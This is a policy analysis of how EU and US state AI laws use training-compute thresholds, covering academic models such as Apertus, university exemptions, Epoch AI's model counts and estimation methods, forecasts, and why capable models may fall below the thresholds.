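Only the lowest European threshold reaches universities today. Universities and non-profit groups have trained several models above 10^23 FLOP, the level the EU treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They have announced none above 10^25, and 10^26 is far out of their reach. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributes the models in the upper European tier to "a handful of companies".

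### The largest models from outside industry

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, developed OLMo. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS, developed Apertus.

| Model | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
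| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 4% | 0.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 9% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 3 32B | about 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 20% | 2% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 67% | 7% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 76% | 8% |

The figures for BLOOM and the smaller Apertus use the formula of six operations per parameter per token. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 32B on 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days, which gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Those chips could not have passed 4.9 × 10^24 even at constant peak speed. For the first Apertus 70B, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used a short program to count every major operation and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 per cent more than the formula gives.

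Apertus 1.5, from July 2026, continues the training of the first version. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that the 70B model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens and the 8B model on another 4 trillion. The estimate in the table assumes that each new token took as much compute as each old one. It is probably a little low, because the new version handles much longer passages, which take more compute per token.

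The Swiss team plans regular updates, according to CSCS (2026). In the EU, further training by the original provider counts towards the model's total training compute. Training on 2 trillion more tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the third update of that size after version 1.5 would bring the 70B model's total above 10^25 FLOP. A university consortium could therefore end up in the tier meant for the most advanced models just by keeping an older one up to date.

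The consortium would have good grounds to contest the classification. The Swiss AI Initiative's public description of the model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, gives an average of 67.5 per cent on six general tests, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Anyone can already download the model, but the consortium would have to protect it against theft if the Commission rejected the argument.

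### What the lower tier required of Apertus

All five models in the table generate text and exceed 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission would normally treat them as general-purpose. BLOOM was on the market before August 2025, so its provider has until August 2027 to comply. Apertus came out a month after the duties began, and its developers had planned for them.

Most of the work concerned copyright. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues dropped a site's text, including copies going back to 2013, if the site blocked any of a list of well-known AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed about 8 per cent of the tokens from their main English collection and 4 per cent from the multilingual one. To keep the model from memorising long passages, they also used a technique called the Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in 50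 when correcting the model's errors. It prevented most word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers version 1.5 and follows the Commission's template. It lists the main datasets by name and reports no licensed or user data. The institute stated that it had not signed the voluntary code of practice. It named no EU representative and, as the provider of a free, open-source model, does not need one.

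The Apertus project therefore lost some data and needed a good deal of legal work. Its report names about a hundred people, including two advisers from the Swiss law firm Vischer. A small research group that spent $125,000 renting chips and released a model trained with just over 10^23 FLOP would also need a copyright policy and a training summary, but would have far fewer people to write them.

### Europe's exclusion for research

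The AI Act excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a model of any size, study it and publish a paper about it without taking on a provider's duties.

It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies once the university releases the model. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. But the act defines supply to the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A laboratory that posts its model only so that colleagues can repeat an experiment can argue that the release is not part of a commercial activity.

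That argument would hardly work for Apertus. Its licence allows commercial use, and Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecommunications company, offers the model to business customers. The Canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to prepare a newsletter.

The effect is a little perverse, because a university has no duties if it keeps its model to itself but may have several if it shares the model, as good scientific practice recommends. The duties for open-source models below 10^25 FLOP are light enough that they probably deter few large projects, but they could matter to small ones.

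### New York's exemption

New York's amended RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, without limiting that exemption to research. The act does not define academic research. A university that studied a frontier model and also sold access to it would presumably be exempt for the research but not for the sales.

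The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that legislators passed first, exempted accredited universities wherever they were. The amended text added the words "in New York State", so Columbia and Cornell are exempt but Carnegie Mellon, in Pennsylvania, apparently is not. The law itself still covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York. Summaries such as Morrison Foerster's omit the in-state limit on the exemption.

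#### If a university hands its model to a company

Under the first version of the RAISE Act, if a developer gave up all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer and took over the duties. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) instead describes a rule under which universities lose their exemption if they later transfer rights to a commercial entity. That doesn't match either version of the act. The first version left the university's exemption in place after a transfer, and the amended version has no transfer rule in its definitions or exceptions.

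Under the amended act, only someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, can be a frontier developer. A company that buys a finished model from a university has done neither. Read literally, the act exempts the university and doesn't treat the buyer as a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

The act requires a new disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owner, but only large frontier developers file those statements. Another provision penalises "any person" who deploys a "large frontier model" without a disclosure, but the act does not define that term. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could try to close the gap by regulation. A buyer that trained the model further might become a frontier developer, though the law is unclear about how to count the compute in that case.

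For now the exemption has almost no practical effect, because no university in New York can train such a model. If one could, the exemption would matter mainly to universities with more than $500 million in revenue, since the main penalties don't apply to developers with less.

### Is a university a "person"?

California's law has "no broad explicit university exemption" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). It imposes duties on any "person" who trains a frontier model, so whether it covers a university depends partly on the university's legal form.

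Stanford, a private university, is legally a trust with corporate powers, so it would normally count as a person under the law. The law counts gross revenue from any source, which for Stanford would include tuition, grants and hospital fees and comes to several billion dollars a year. If Stanford trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would be a large frontier developer with the same duties as Google, while an independent start-up with $400 million in revenue and an identical model would have the lighter duties. Illinois has no university exemption either, so Northwestern in the same position would also need a yearly independent audit.

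It is less clear whether the laws cover public universities. New York's law defines "person" with a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization", which seems to leave out the State University of New York even without the exemption. California courts usually don't read "person" to include public bodies unless the Legislature has made that clear. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not persons under California's False Claims Act, but that the private operators of charter schools were.

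On that approach, the University of California might have no duties for a model that would make Stanford a large frontier developer. This difference is probably an accident of drafting and has nothing to do with risk or resources. The state could address it in its yearly review. Under the section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces, the Department of Technology is to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". Total revenue is a poor measure of a university's resources for AI, because a university can have high hospital revenue and very few chips.

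### Universities that work with companies

A university is most likely to cross a high threshold with a company's help. Who has the duties then depends on the arrangement.

New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A company and a university that trained a frontier model together could therefore count as one developer, and that developer would not be an accredited university. The university might keep its own exemption, but the company would not gain one.

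In the EU, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, but the provider can still be hard to identify. CSCS announced Apertus 1.5 as a release by ETH Zurich, EPFL and itself, while the EU summary names the Swiss National AI Institute as the provider. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation of that summary, lists the Swiss AI Initiative. This uncertainty matters little for a model in the lower tier, but above 10^25 FLOP the regulator would need to know whom to fine.

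**Rented or donated computing.** Under the state laws, the developer is whoever trained the model and used the computing. This can't mean the owner of the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs and the laws were written partly to cover them. A university that trains a model with a company's cloud credits is therefore the developer. The cloud company's revenue does not count towards the university's, because the laws add up revenue only across bodies that control one another or share an owner. If the company's engineers ran the training, it would be much easier to argue that the company was a developer too.

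A spin-out, a company founded by professors to develop their research, has no academic exemption, even in New York. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The university's revenue counts towards the spin-out's only if the university controls the company. Universities usually hold minority stakes, so a spin-out would normally stay in the lighter tier until its own revenue passed $500 million. In the EU, the research exclusion would end once the company put the model on the market.

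### Should universities be exempt?

Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* interprets New York's exemption as an answer to criticism of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The case for exempting universities is that they pay for compliance out of grants and that their work is mostly public already. Safety researchers may also need to train a model to misbehave so they can study the behaviour, and a law written for products is poorly suited to that work. No university can reach 10^26 operations alone, so the exemption does not reduce safety today.

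That last point is an equally strong argument against the exemption, because universities do not need protection from a law that cannot reach them. The lighter duties are also small. In New York, an ordinary model card (a short public description of a model) satisfies the transparency requirement if it contains the required facts, most of which developers of open models already publish. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university trains it, and nobody can recall its parameters once they are public.

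The drawback of an exemption will grow as computing gets cheaper, or if a government pays for one very large academic run. Europe's approach seems better to me in principle because it exempts the experiment but applies the duties once other people can use the model. New York's text would let a university release a frontier model to the public as part of its research without reporting anything.

#### The campaign against the RAISE Act

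Some universities belong to the AI Alliance, a group that opposed the New York law. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that the alliance had spent about $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, and that these may have reached more than two million people. Its members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern, as well as Meta, IBM and Intel. In June 2025 the alliance wrote to legislators that the bill was "unworkable". Its advertisements began in November and warned about jobs and investment.

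When the campaign began, the bill already exempted all accredited universities doing academic research, so the universities' interest in it was indirect. Academics depend on models that companies release for download. The first version of the bill banned risky releases, and companies might have responded by releasing no models, since they cannot control a model once others have downloaded it.

It is unclear whether the universities knew about the campaign. Field asked them, but only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment in time for publication. Several had other links with AI companies. Northeastern, for example, has an agreement with Anthropic that gives 50,000 students and staff access to Claude. But a university's membership of an alliance is weak evidence of what its leaders think about a particular bill.

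Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would weaken it, and the amended version of March 2026 dropped the ban on risky releases. A campaign of that size is unlikely to have been the main cause, because much larger technology interests were also lobbying. The final text gave universities outside New York less protection than the bill the alliance had opposed.

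### Biological models

A threshold aimed at chatbots can miss models like Evo 2. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with NVIDIA and researchers at Stanford and other universities, and published it in February 2025. Evo 2 learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter of the sequence. Researchers can use it to predict whether a mutation is harmful or to generate new DNA sequences.

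The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 22 times the 10^23 threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, but less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold and about 2 per cent of the American states' threshold.

President Trump had revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. Its reporting duty applied to companies, so even if the order had stayed in force, the Arc Institute might not have had to report, though NVIDIA perhaps would have. No current threshold replaces the old one, since a model that generates only DNA probably falls outside both the state laws and the EU's test for a general-purpose model.

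Evo 2's developers took their own precaution by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so that the model would be poor at working with them. But they released the model for anyone to download. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that retraining it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability. The precaution therefore makes misuse harder, but a capable team could get around part of it.

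None of this makes an attack likely. Turning a sequence into a working virus takes laboratory skill, and the genomes of many dangerous viruses are public anyway. But Evo 2 weakens an assumption behind the general thresholds, that the most dangerous models are also the most expensive and so come from rich companies. A biology model that deserves a safety check can cost a small fraction as much as a leading chatbot, and academic and non-profit teams are among the main developers of biology models.

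An academic exemption would matter much more for a biological threshold than for a general one. Exempting academics from the general threshold of 10^26 operations would currently excuse nobody. A well-funded laboratory can reach the biological threshold of 10^23 on its own, so an exemption there could excuse many of the developers the threshold was meant to identify.

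## How many models and developers are above the line, and how does anyone know?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly announced models that it estimates are at or above the upper European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, all of them companies. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below the threshold but could not rule out that they reach it.

| Developer | Models listed | Largest numerical estimate |
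|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training at the time) |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5) |
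| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |

Several of these developers are not usually considered leading AI labs. Aramco is Saudi Arabia's oil company, and Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu began as start-ups in the United States, France and China. Six of the 33 models were trained with between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, all from Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu. If the threshold were a fifth higher, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection would drop off the list.

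Epoch AI looked for candidates among the recent releases of leading labs, the top scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed the releases of seven large companies exhaustively and those of other developers only briefly, so a model from a lesser-known company is more likely to be missing than one from Google. A model that its developer never announced cannot appear.

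The count of "over 30" models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates from June 2025, about a year and a half ago, and there appears to be no newer public list. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace the total would now be near 70, though this is a rough extrapolation.

### How Epoch AI arrives at a number

Few of the figures come from the developers. Epoch AI rates 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative.

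The simplest case is when the developer reports the training compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2. If a company publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training text, Epoch AI can count the operations, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B. For GPT-4, it estimated the compute from the hardware and training time, which it pieced together from secondhand reports.

Sometimes a model's training compute can be estimated only from what it cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large from its training cost and the price a cloud company charged for GPUs. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that runs from just above the European threshold to the American one.

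A single assumption can put a model on the list. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on benchmarks, so Epoch AI assumed it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and entered 1.0 × 10^25.

When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Because newer models get more out of the same compute, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's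 o1, which owe part of their performance to extra computing when they answer.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the other models. In seven such tests the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family at once, the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a member trained with 6.3 × 10^24. Five of the seven tests were on models below the threshold, and the method put two of those five above it.

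An error of that size matters for several models on the list. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from its scores, and if that is 2.2 times too high, the real figure is about 7 × 10^24. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is even less precise. Based on the probable size of earlier Claude models, Epoch AI estimated that Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold. Anthropic has said that outsiders overestimate its compute.

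The list is good evidence of which companies train very large models, but weak evidence that every leading model is large, because Epoch AI found many of its candidates by their scores and then estimated the compute of some of them from the same scores. For o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video models Sora and Veo, it had no numerical estimate and relied on the models' quality and on how much computing power their developers had. If a company had trained an excellent model with unusually little compute and did not disclose this, the procedure would probably have placed the model above the line. Epoch AI advises leaving score-based estimates out of any study of how compute relates to performance.

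### How many models to expect

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the computing power used for AI worldwide and assumed it would multiply by about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical trend of 6.3, and they gave the forecast three times the weight. They also assumed developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

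The last step was to divide this training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023 the split followed a steady pattern. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of the compute. Kumar and Manning assumed the pattern would continue and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead of the total. Its median scenario assumes that the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models grows 18 per cent a year. That growth in the largest run would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. Epoch AI counts separate training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one model.

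In the table, the brackets after Kumar and Manning's medians give their 90 per cent range. The brackets after Epoch AI's give its conservative and aggressive scenarios.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
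| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

The two forecasts for 2026 are close, but they are not independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's data on notable models. Kumar and Manning also ran their calculation for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent range. This supports their forecast less than a test on new data would, because they had used data from those same years to set up the calculation.

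Both forecasts use a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving one, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028.

#### What has happened since

Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP was on track when Epoch AI last counted. Their calculation gave 23 models by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By June 2025 it had found 33, which was already within the forecast range for the end of that year.

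The number of known models above 10^26 grew more slowly. An older extrapolation in Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* projected that the leading models would pass that level in 2024, but the first one, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Grok 4 followed a few months later, too late for the list. Including Claude Opus 4, there were three known models by mid-2025, which is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year.

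In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. The largest runs had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate someone would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 within a year of Grok 4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was for two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five.

Either the largest training runs stopped growing so fast or companies stopped disclosing their size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were getting too little in return for larger pre-training runs, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, widely disappointed. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the exact compute of most frontier models is often proprietary. Epoch AI could estimate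 Grok-2's training compute with high precision because xAI and Elon Musk had published details of their hardware. The top of the table may therefore partly reflect which company discloses the most about its hardware.

Forecasts of how many models will be above the 10^26 threshold at the end of 2026 range from 10 to 80. Nobody can check them yet, and the latest public list includes two models.

### What a regulator has besides estimates

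A regulator can ask the developer, who knows a model's training compute much better than any outsider. In the EU, providers notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk through EU SEND, a confidential platform for sending documents to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers also use it to report incidents and to request that a model's classification be reassessed.

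Providers must also keep records of how they estimated their compute. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is far narrower than the one on Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, but a provider that calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could still have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the line.

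If the AI Office doubts a compute figure, it has the power to demand the records or evaluate the model itself. But an evaluation measures a model's capabilities, which Epoch AI's tests show are only loosely tied to compute. An evaluation could expose a figure that is off by a factor of ten, but would be unlikely to expose one that is off by a factor of two.

The AI Office does not seem to have asked about compute so far. According to Mondaq, the requests it sent in August 2026 covered security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training summaries. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

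#### Cloud companies

Cloud companies' bills could provide an independent check. A regulator could take the chip-hours of a training run from them and estimate its compute by assuming 40 per cent utilisation. If the real utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the usual range for large runs, the true figure would be within a quarter of the estimate. That is within the margin the Commission allows developers.

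Checking a developer's training compute against a supplier's bill would be harder in practice, because the bill does not separate the final training run from failed experiments or from serving users. Google, Meta and xAI own data centres, so no outside supplier bills them for those machines. Epoch AI tracks data centre construction through satellite images and building permits, which can show what a company could have trained but not what it did train.

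The laws in force place their duties on developers and do not require cloud companies to report a customer's training run.

#### The American states

California has no equivalent of the European notification. Each company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and the state mostly learns that a company is covered from the company's own compliance.

New York will know somewhat more from January 2027, when large frontier developers must file disclosure statements. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and the statement must include whatever else the new state office requires. The office could therefore ask for compute figures, but a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will not file.

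Finding such companies takes people who follow the field. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for model providers wrote that nobody at the AI Office had this job. They recommended a technical foresight unit and 100 staff for the AI safety unit.

### How many developers each law covers

The drafters of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties in Europe's upper tier. Epoch AI's 12 companies fit that range, but Epoch AI counted worldwide, and a company that does not offer its model in the EU has no duties there. The drafters were also thinking of the most advanced models, and they warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon take in hundreds of others. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, let providers contest the classification quickly, or consider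 measures other than compute.

The lower tier is much larger. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 of which counted as notable. According to Mondaq, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary. Other providers, such as the Swiss consortium behind Apertus, had already complied, so the tier must include at least several dozen providers.

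Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and that this threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But Epoch AI's high-precision estimate puts Grok-3 above 10^26, and Brookings does not name Grok-3's developer, xAI.

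If no company had passed the threshold or started a training run that would, the law would cover nobody. Brookings seems to have assumed that revenue above $500 million is enough on its own for a company to be covered, but the law applies the revenue test only to companies that are already frontier developers. Five to eight companies may still be about right today, but the argument for that number does not work.

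Published disclosures support a lower number. In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), WilmerHale noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26, and expected more to do so. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic had passed it. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so they should cover much the same companies. South Korea uses the same 10^26 figure but adds two conditions, which can only reduce the number.

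Some of the disagreement comes from revised estimates. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning, citing Epoch AI, reported two public models above 10^26. Epoch AI's later list has only one from before that date, so Epoch AI had probably lowered its estimate for another model.

The number of models also doesn't directly show how many companies are regulated. OpenAI accounts for 8 of the 33 models. Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models they forecast may be sold only in China, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose models in Europe. Companies that modify someone else's model could increase the number of regulated companies.

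The laws and the databases also measure compute differently. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main training figure, while the EU and California add it to the total. A model that passes 10^26 operations only when reinforcement learning is included counts as a frontier model in California, but a count based on Epoch AI's main figure could leave it out.

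## Why can a leading model fall below the line?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of them had advanced the frontier of AI ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, on a Chinese technology news site, reports his view that outsiders overestimate how much computing Claude needs and that much recent progress has come from better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, gave the same figure that day and said many of the models used far less.

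A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still not be a "frontier model" as California, New York and Illinois define the term.

The article doesn't give a total for any single model or describe the work Anthropic counted. If Anthropic counted only pre-training, a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could still pass 10^26 under California's rules, which also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The word "most" also suggests that at least one model did pass 10^26, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer.

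Outsiders cannot check the figure without the company's records, but it fits earlier evidence. In a note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the writer Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him early in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but the disclosure does not simply serve its interests. McCandlish also said that a lower threshold of 10^25, which the company has proposed since June, would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

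### Better algorithms

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. At the fastest, it would take 1.7 × 10^24 in a year.

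The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since then, a developer now needs only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for what would have taken 10^26 in 2023. The slower estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, in which efficiency doubles every nine months, gives about 5 × 10^24. Both results are below even the European threshold. The estimate of a sixtyfold fall each year cannot have held for the whole period, because it would reduce 10^26 to about 2 × 10^20, which one A100 chip can perform in roughly a week. That estimate may describe one fast year or a few particular abilities.

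Better algorithms alone don't push leading models below a fixed line, because a company can use the saved compute for a larger run, as companies did until recently. But a larger run also needs chips that the company wants for other things. If OpenAI had continued the earlier trend in its GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

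Efficiency and a shortage of chips are enough to explain why a strong model falls below 10^26, even if its developer had no wish to avoid regulation. McCandlish expects the effect to grow as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

### Post-training and computing at the time of use

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss, which measures how well the base model predicts text. In December, Kaplan presented evidence for this in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use pre-training loss as a common speed limit. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the OpenAI figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

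| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four and the second-lowest score. Its training compute is also the highest that Epoch AI has estimated numerically for an OpenAI model, so a rule based on compute would have picked it out before o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

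Kaplan was arguing against a competitor's proposal, and the scores come from his own company. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew a similar conclusion from loss data that OpenAI published. He found little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

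California and the EU both count reinforcement learning towards a model's compute total, so a developer that does enough of it will cross the line. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may have added much more ability than a FLOP of pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in how capable they are.

A user or developer can also raise performance after training by using more compute on each answer, for example by having the model reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much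 compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

The cost limits who would do this. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the first exchange raises the price to between $1 and $10, and the second to between $1,000 and $10,000. No company could run a popular chatbot at those prices, but someone who needed a single working cyberattack might consider them cheap. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

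*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible rules for the use of models, finds that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute, and none on the computing done when a model is used. A training threshold could hardly include that computing, because a developer cannot know before release how much of it customers will use on each question.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer use the results of a large training run without paying for one. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a competitor would need a trillion tokens of a leading model's output to capture most of its ability. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6, that output would cost $25 million.

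The training compute is small by comparison. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer would probably start from an ordinary pre-trained model. If pre-training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 5.6 × 10^24, a little over half the European threshold.

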